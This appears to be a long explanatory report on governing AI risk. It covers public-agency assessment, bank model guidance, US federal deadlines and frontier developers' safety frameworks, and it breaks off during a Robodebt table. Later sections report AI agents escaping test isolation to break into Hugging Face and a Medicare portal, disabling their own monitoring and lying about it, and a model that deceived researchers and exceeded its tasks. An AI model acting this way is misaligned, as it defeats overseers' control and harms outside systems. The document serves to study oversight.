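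A person should approve steps that the agency cannot easily reverse, such as sending money or deleting a file. Requiring approval for every step would bring back the problem of the overloaded caseworker, who soon approves everything. Automatic approval has limits too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. Its title implies that a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe action must also refuse some safe ones. For repayments, this is acceptable because staff can handle the ones it refuses.

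Staff must also be able to stop the agent by cancelling its access instead of asking it to stop. They need to know what happens to half-finished work, because an agent halted between closing an old payment record and opening a new one could leave an applicant with neither. The agency should test stopping the agent this way before launch and after each major change.

### Retirement

The agency should decide before launch what would make it retire the model, such as two failed reviews in a row or a simpler check that works as well. Otherwise the agency may keep using it because stopping would mean admitting that the money was wasted.

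The model's effects continue after the agency switches it off. Some applicants will still have stopped payments or open appeals, and other departments may have copied its scores. The agency should settle those cases, remove the scores from other systems, cancel the model's access and make the supplier return or delete the data. It should keep the final model version and the decision records for as long as people can appeal, since an applicant may need them to show why the agency stopped their payments.

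## Deciding across many AI projects

Suppose a few years later the benefits agency has 40 AI systems in use or in development. Each has its own assessment and a manager who thinks the system is worth having. The agency has to decide which systems should get most of its reviewers' time, and what to do when several projects look acceptable separately but do too much harm together.

### Who proposes, reviews, accepts and stops

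| Role | Who at the agency | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Head of fraud control | Asks for the system and keeps its assessment up to date |
| Independent reviewer | An analyst from the statistics office | Checks the evidence and comments in writing |
| Risk owner | Director of benefits | Signs to accept the residual risk, or refuses |
| Portfolio board | Deputy chief executive, with the heads of law, privacy, data and finance | Sets limits across projects and can stop any of them |

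The reviewer's job is *independent validation*, which means review by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its launch.

The risk owner is the hardest role to assign. The Office of Management and Budget wants US agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the programme's results. These officials know how a wrongful fraud flag affects an applicant, and they can decide quickly, but they usually want the project to succeed. The director of benefits may have promised the minister savings from the fraud model, so someone outside the director's department also needs the power to stop the project.

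It makes sense to require fewer people to stop a system than to start one. Any board member might be able to suspend the fraud model for a week, while restarting it would take a decision by the whole board. Suspending the model unnecessarily lets some fraud go undetected, but this is less serious than delaying a needed suspension, which can lead to applicants losing their homes.

### From project lists to one register

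A *risk register* lists risks with an estimate, an owner and a planned response for each. Projects keep their own registers, and an *enterprise risk register* combines the most important entries from the whole organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how technology registers can feed an enterprise risk profile, which leaders use to see the organisation's main risks together. The document, NIST's October draft of Special Publication 800-221, Revision 1, covers information and communications technology in general, so an agency following it would consider AI alongside cyberattacks and ordinary system failures.

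The benefits agency could build its register in four steps:

1. Each project records its risks in the same units, such as people affected and weeks without income.
2. Each department merges duplicates and adds up the harms that fall on the same people.
3. The department passes up any risk that exceeds a set level or appears in several projects.
4. The board compares the totals with the agency's risk tolerance, and gives each risk an owner with enough authority to reduce it.

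The second step can change a decision. Suppose the fraud model, after careful review by caseworkers, wrongly stops payments to 297 honest applicants a year. An identity check and a tool that compares incomes each wrongly stop payments to 396. Each project is well below the agency's limit of 1% of honest applicants, or 990 people. Together they stop payments to as many as 1,089 people, or fewer if the systems affect some of the same people. Reviewers who assess each project separately could approve all three without noticing that the agency had exceeded its limit.

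The register would show this only if projects reported numbers, because three "low" ratings from a risk matrix would still look low on the board's summary. The summary also needs a column for harm to people outside the agency. Without one, finance staff may leave out wrongful stops, which cost the agency almost nothing.

### Risks that projects share

Suppose five of the 40 systems, including the writing assistant, use the same supplier's language model. Each project team estimates a 5% chance that its model will be unusable for at least a week in the coming year. If the five failures were independent, the chance of all five happening in the same year would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But if the cause is always a fault in the shared model, all five fail together, and the chance is one in 20.

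Both cases have the same expected number of failures, 0.25 a year, so adding up the project registers would not reveal the difference. Checking each project's plan for coping with a failure separately can also miss it. If each project plans to borrow 12 of the same 20 caseworkers while its system is down, any one plan works on its own, but if all the systems fail at once, the projects will need 60 people.

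Shared suppliers are a practical concern for the US government. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) arranged for agencies to use models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $1 or less over the following year. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reports that at least seven of about 20 agency compliance plans mentioned the GSA, its deals or its tool for testing models. An agency has good reason to choose a cheap model that another agency has already tested, but if many choose the same one, a single bad update could affect them all.

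Agencies can also share mistakes in testing. The Office of Management and Budget tells them to reuse each other's code, models and performance assessments, which avoids a lot of duplicated work. But if the original testers never compared error rates between groups, every agency that relies on their results lacks that comparison too.

Using several suppliers would reduce the shared risk, but it costs more and gives staff more products to learn. The benefits agency could start by recording each system's underlying model and version in the inventory, then sorting it by model. It could also keep a second model tested and ready for its most important uses, and rehearse how it would work if all five systems stopped for a week.

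### What banks learned about independent review

Banks have dealt with large numbers of models for longer than most organisations. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, is based on "effective challenge", or critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence, which means they should have no stake in the result, understand both the model and the business, and have the authority to take their findings to senior managers. Banks should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix.

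According to the guidance, a bank also cannot rely on a model's users to challenge it, because they tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. For example, a fraud team whose success depends on the number of cases it opens is unlikely to complain that a model flags too many people.

Any organisation could easily track how often its reviewers have caused a model to change, which the 2011 guidance treats as a sign of their influence. If the benefits agency's reviewer has approved all 40 systems without changes, the reviewer more likely lacks time or authority, though the projects may be unusually good.

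In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and still advises banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under the new one the timing can depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and the available data. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models annually.

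Under the new guidance, a bank can use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided it considers suitable controls, such as limits on use. The 2011 guidance allowed something similar when data was scarce. In assessing validation, rigour now matters more than the reviewers' position in the organisation. This change is smaller than it appears, because the 2011 guidance already treated independence as a way to get honest reviews, to be judged by its results.

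Concentrating reviews on important models makes good use of limited staff, since reviewing a trivial model every year does little to reduce risk. But a busy manager can more easily postpone a review that has no fixed date. An organisation could set a yearly review date for its top-tier models and let the risk owner decide when to review the rest.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend. SR 26-2 covers a bank's conventional fraud model but not an AI agent that moves customers' money, although the agent could do more damage in an hour. The regulators cite the technology's novelty. It is also technically difficult to validate, because validators usually compare a model's numerical estimates with what happened later, and an AI-written letter to a customer has no single correct outcome to compare it with.

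Banks must still manage the risk from the excluded tools. A footnote to SR 26-2 leaves them to choose suitable controls, and regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. Stanley (2026) also argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face these risks.

The OCC's November framework for examiners fills part of the gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks for systems that change continuously. Internal reports may cover concentrations, such as heavy reliance on one supplier. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, which is consistent with recording AI risks in the same register as other risks.

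### The US government's April 2026 deadline

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI, or stop that use. The seven are testing before launch, an independently reviewed impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route to human review and appeal, and feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the existing process, and cover data, costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Monitoring must detect changes in how or where the agency uses the system, and human oversight must include a fail-safe where practicable.

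Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. This officer keeps the inventory, sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses, arranges independent review and oversees compliance. By the banks' standard this is a weak arrangement, because the officer who oversees these controls must also promote the adoption of AI.

The large agencies also had to set up a governance board within 90 days. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs the board, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and its members include people responsible for law, privacy, civil rights, budgets and security. This mix should help the board notice risks that a technical team would miss. Under the memorandum, the board's role is to coordinate and govern the use of AI, but it has no specific power to stop a system.

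The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, put the reasons in writing, recertify the waiver each year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots that the officer certifies need no waiver, but the officer must keep a central record of them.

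FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, asked 28 federal agencies in April 2026 how they had met the AI risk management deadline. It reported the main results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
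| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any that failed the standards |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, without a finished monitoring plan or independent review |
| State | Listed two high-impact uses, with no information about appeals |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use, and had not met every requirement for another |
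| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline had an effect, because four of its systems returned to an earlier stage or went out of use. Its 90 completed entries are weaker evidence, because they show that staff filled in the fields but not how well staff tested the systems.

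Publishing the inventories had some value even when the answers were poor. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but readers could see from NASA's published inventory that two of those safeguards were unfinished.

Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration.

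Meeting every requirement in the budget office's guidance would still leave privacy gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the office that audits the government for Congress, compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and found that it fully addressed only two.

### Correction or evasion?

An agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact no longer has to follow the seven practices for it. The agency might do this to avoid work or to correct an earlier mistake.

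The Energy Department's changes, which concerned Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, look more like corrections. Both are general office tools, and using one to summarise a meeting does not decide anyone's rights. The EPA's system managed records, which also sounds fairly harmless, though it could matter a great deal if it decided what the agency deleted.

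The personnel office also thinks that agencies have been too cautious. In a memo of 27 August 2026, it advised them that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring figures is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not the decision's "principal basis".

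That reasonably describes a careful review, but agencies often do not know whether their reviews are careful. Under the memo's reasoning, an agency can assume its review is independent and so skip the testing that would show whether it is.

Suppose an agency uses AI to rank 2,000 job applicants, and an official carefully reads the top 50 files. The official has independently reviewed those 50, but the ranking alone has effectively rejected the other 1,950. If the agency applied the memo's test to each applicant, it would have to treat this use of AI as high-impact.

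Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he was concerned that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job without counting as high-impact. He had seen similar reasoning in several agencies' inventories.

The evidence for evasion is strongest where agencies give no reasons. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security's January inventory often used the label "determined not high-impact". In a later update the department downgraded a few more uses, including Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity system, and FedScoop found no justification for that change. Just Security had already criticised the department for interpreting the previous administration's rule narrowly. The downgrade may still be correct, but outsiders can't check it without the department's reasons.

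The Small Business Administration is the closest real case to the invented benefits agency. In April it was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general reported that it had never convened its AI governance board and had left a pilot out of its inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot, under a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir, looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said it was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and made six recommendations, all of which the agency accepted.

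Both readings are therefore right about some systems, and the number of downgrades cannot show which is more common. Agencies could show which reading fits each system by publishing a dated reason for each change and having someone outside the project approve it. An inspector could then check a sample, but would also have to look for systems missing from the inventory, as the Small Business Administration's pilot was.

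### Staff and money

Reviewing a portfolio takes more people than many government agencies have. FedScoop found that in their 2025 compliance plans, agencies repeatedly listed a lack of AI skills and resources among the barriers to using AI. Companies may staff and fund the work differently.

Tiering makes the workload more manageable. Suppose a full review takes the benefits agency's reviewer 25 days and a light one takes two. If six of the 40 systems need full reviews, the total is 218 days, or about one person's working year. Full reviews of all 40 would take 1,000 days, or nearly five people working for a year. The agency should pay for reviews from a central budget, because reviewers who depend on project managers for their funding have a reason to please them.

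Some officials want to save staff time by removing people from the process. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would give AI agents minimal permissions, monitor them continuously, and let them run alone only where the agency had a good risk management framework. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people involved.

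Rojas's approach may work for routine network tasks that staff can easily reverse, but for the fraud model the harm would outweigh the saving. Dropping caseworker review would save the benefits agency about €104,000 a year, at €50 for each of 2,085 flags. If good reviewers clear 80% of the honest people flagged, however, another 1,188 would lose payments without review, which at €600 each is about €713,000 of harm. Most of that harm would not appear in the agency's budget, so a board that looked only at the budget could easily make the wrong choice.

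When staff are short, the board can also approve fewer projects. The Library of Congress often gets more proposals for AI experiments than it can support, its director of digital strategy told the conference. The benefits agency could let a new high-tier project start only when a reviewer is available, and retire systems that save little. Project managers would have to wait, but otherwise nobody would have time to consider each approval properly.

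### What a small organisation can leave out

A town council with three AI systems does not need a portfolio board, a separate risk department or a team of modellers. The US rules similarly require a governance board only at large agencies, though small ones must still have a chief AI officer, keep an inventory and follow the seven practices for high-impact uses. Under the 2011 banking guidance, small banks that relied on suppliers' models might not need their own model developers, as long as they chose models suited to their business.

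The council could keep its inventory and risk register in one spreadsheet and discuss them at an ordinary management meeting twice a year. It could give low-tier tools a one-page assessment and approve similar uses together. A probabilistic risk model would probably be a waste of time.

The council should still name someone who can stop each system, test important systems on its own cases and give people a way to appeal. Someone who did not choose the system should also check the results. If the council has nobody suitable, it could swap reviewers with a neighbouring council, which would take each of them a few days a year.

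A council that wrongly stops payments to 12 people affects far fewer people than the benefits agency does, but the harm to each person is no smaller, because they still have rent to pay. The council also has fewer cases from which to learn that something is wrong. Councils that use the same supplier could combine their test results, which would help them find differences in error rates between groups that none could detect alone. Each council would still need to check what happens locally after the system flags a case.

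## How frontier AI developers assess their models

Unlike the benefits agency's fraud model, a general-purpose language model has many uses. The model behind the agency's writing assistant might also write software or help a chemist plan an experiment, and its developer cannot estimate the harm from every use.

Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, start from a few possible disasters and ask whether a model could help cause one. They test what the model can do and choose safeguards based on the results. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for doing this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies.

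These frameworks don't cover every error that matters to customers. A model could pass every test in its developer's framework and still put one applicant's details into another applicant's letter, so an agency that uses the model to write letters has to check for that itself.

### From a severe risk to a release decision

The best-known frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three developers begin by choosing which severe risks to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

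The developer then sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a disaster, then defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Google calls these thresholds critical capability levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that automate AI research, which Anthropic admits is difficult to put into practice. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two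 such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February 2026.

The next step is testing, which can reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of the model. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of independent attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Google therefore tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power during tests. It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers.

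If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds two main kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards, such as filters and account checks, make the model harder to misuse. Security safeguards protect its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could remove the other protections. Google recommends stronger security for models that could fully automate its AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks. It thinks society has better defences against cyberattacks, and that the strictest security would probably hold back innovation more than is warranted.

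Finally, someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google supports that decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, whenever a model reaches a critical level. But none of the three companies gives a maximum probability of disaster it would accept.

### Where the three frameworks differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
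| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research and loss of human control |
| Models used only inside the company | Must publish a risk analysis for some | Safeguards during development at the "Critical" level | Deployment safeguards for some high-risk uses, but not against misuse |
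| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| If rivals are less careful | Can count in favour of going ahead, but the board and an independent trust must approve if it plays a major role | Can adjust its own requirements | Can count as a reason why a release adds little risk |

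The risks each company chooses to cover affect what it has to look for. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company can deal with them in other ways. Only Google has a threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This omission does seem to make it hard for outsiders to hold OpenAI to the framework, though a vague rule can still guide people who want to follow it.

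Google's rules cover testing in detail, but their governance section is a single paragraph that does not name the people or committee who can refuse a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the new version an improvement but the governance section thin.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. It originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

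Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. This promise does not cover a close race against careless rivals, which is the most worrying case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to do so.

In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must also cover the competitors' models and safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must then approve it. This is a stronger check than Google's, which treats rivals' weaker safeguards as one factor among several.

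### What the law now requires

Developers wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but legislators have since built on them. GovAI names three laws that did so.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Main duties for developers of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents |
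| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |

These duties concern general-purpose models, so the EU's delay for high-risk systems does not affect them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must meet the Act's duties in some other way.

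California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue are required to have a framework, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The rule also makes vague frameworks legally safer, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a precise test score.

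Companies can also set out their legal commitments in a separate document from their better-known policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach. The new framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of casualties. Anthropic likewise handles California's definitions in a separate document.

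None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Developers assess their own models and initially decide whether to release them, and regulators can intervene later.

### Grading twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria that adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

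They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The gap is widest in governance, where developers can borrow methods that other industries, such as banking, already use. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Assigning someone to check decisions independently doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but it does take money and some willingness to be contradicted.

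Most developers also scored close to zero on plans for finding risks that nobody has yet identified. They usually test for a fixed list of dangers, so they can miss dangers that aren't on it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For models that escape human control, the companies described few safeguards that were ready to use, and mostly described research they hoped to do.

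Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their criteria are also demanding, and partly their own, because one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal behind them. A different group might have weighted the criteria differently. The comparison between companies seems more informative than the percentages, since it shows that at least one competitor has already made many of the promises a company lacks.

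The larger limitation is that the researchers graded documents. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they point out that a company may not do what it has written. A company may also do more than it has written. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and announced safeguards that went beyond its published framework. The same announcement revealed a gap in its monitoring. The framework had not changed since April 2025, so its grade would not have reflected the new measures or the gap. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since the evaluation, so their scores may be out of date.

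### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models is a good test of how thresholds affect decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model meets one of the two definitions of that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

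Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted before it was certain, having reached its conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model wherever it was working as an agent.

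OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The threshold worked as intended, because it triggers safeguards and does not ban a release. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had applied its rule but had little basis for judging whether three and a half weeks of extra work had made the model safe enough.

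On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

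This is fairly strong evidence that an internal assessment can stop a product, because OpenAI gave up something valuable. The new model was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at working without help.

This case is weaker evidence for capability thresholds. OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical, and it rejected this one for its behaviour. None of the framework's three tracked categories measures whether a model lies, so a developer that tested only for dangerous abilities could have missed the problem. It is also unclear whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have approved a slightly better model, or this one under more pressure to launch.

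### The incidents that testing did not prevent

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking part in an internal test of their hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards so that the test would show their full skill. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

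Testing whether a model can break into computers is itself risky, because testers have to let the model try. The more realistic the test, the more harm the model can do if containment fails. The test therefore needs its own risk assessment, covering what the model can access and who can stop it.

OpenAI's framework was poorly suited to this problem. It requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. So the models that carried out the attack had a lower rating, and the rule did not cover them.

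OpenAI also did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another break-in besides the one at Hugging Face. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*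 (2026).

The Medicare breach would have fallen far below the framework's definition of severe harm, and probably outside California's reporting duty, which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A company can therefore follow such a framework faithfully and still have an agent break into a government system. For ordinary harms, a frontier developer needs the same kind of assessment as any other organisation, including a plan for telling those affected promptly. In this case, the owner of the health data portal was left uninformed for three months.

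In response, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It extended monitoring to all training of this kind, and to tests with tools, for models at or above a set level of ability. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so an agent could have kept working for about an hour after the suspicious activity was spotted.

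Campbell (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI had decided to end internet access for frontier models during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

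These measures deal directly with the earlier failures, but monitoring can fail too. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. A monitor gives little protection against an agent that can switch it off, so the agent should not have permission to change it.

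### Should developers assess themselves?

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do because they can test a model with its safeguards removed, examine its internal activity and compare it with earlier versions, months before the public sees it. OpenAI's monitors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output, which an outsider could not do without deep access to the company's systems.

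Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI began a partial pause overnight after a few days of test results. A regulator might have taken months to request the data, find experts and hear objections, while the work continued.

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough usually want to release it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement in normal cases. Both may be conscientious, but a delay costs the company money and may cause it to lose its lead. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies do not always give in to this pressure. Outsiders do not know how often they have, because companies do not have to disclose that they approved a model whose safety was in doubt.

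Competition makes the problem worse when developers judge their own risk by comparison with others. If ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they add about one percentage point, but each can truthfully claim that stopping alone would remove only a tenth of that increase. The benefits agency's board can add up such risks and stop a project, but no one has that power over all frontier developers.

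Outside review would help with the conflict of interest, and both companies have moved towards it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic wants reviewers who have no financial stake in it and do not depend on companies like it for all their income. But it has to commission a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information.

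These reviewers can criticise a decision, but neither company lets them stop a release. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Until someone has that authority, developers could publish their pass marks before testing, as the benefits agency could, and let an outside reviewer confirm the results before launch. They would still keep most of their advantages in knowledge and speed.

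## Whether assessment prevents unintended harm

The case for assessing AI systems depends on three claims: that organisations carry out the assessments, that the assessments change what they build, and that those changes reduce harm. There is less evidence for the second claim than for the first, and least for the third.

| Claim | Best evidence for AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations do the assessments | Public inventories, Canada's published assessments, New York's hiring audits | Fairly good, and it shows large gaps |
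| Assessments change designs | Single cases such as Amsterdam's, and the few systems US agencies withdrew around the April 2026 deadline | Some, mostly anecdotal |
| The changes reduce harm | Hardly any comparison of harm from assessed and unassessed systems | Very weak |

Johnson and Heidari noted in 2023 that many of the best-known assessment forms had been released without any public evaluation of whether they worked. The forms may still work, but the harms they prevent don't lead to inquiries. Failures are much better recorded, and two of the best documented come from benefits agencies.

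### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but an AI system could easily have the same faults. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the annual figures their employers gave the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year.

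The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging the year's income would give A$500 for every fortnight, so this person would seem to have hidden income and would get a bill.

Officials had evidence of trouble at every stage of the Robodebt scheme, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), and a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

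| Stage | What officials had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, 2014 | Legal advice that averaging might not fit the law, and an analysis showing that it gave wrong debts | Carried on developing the scheme |
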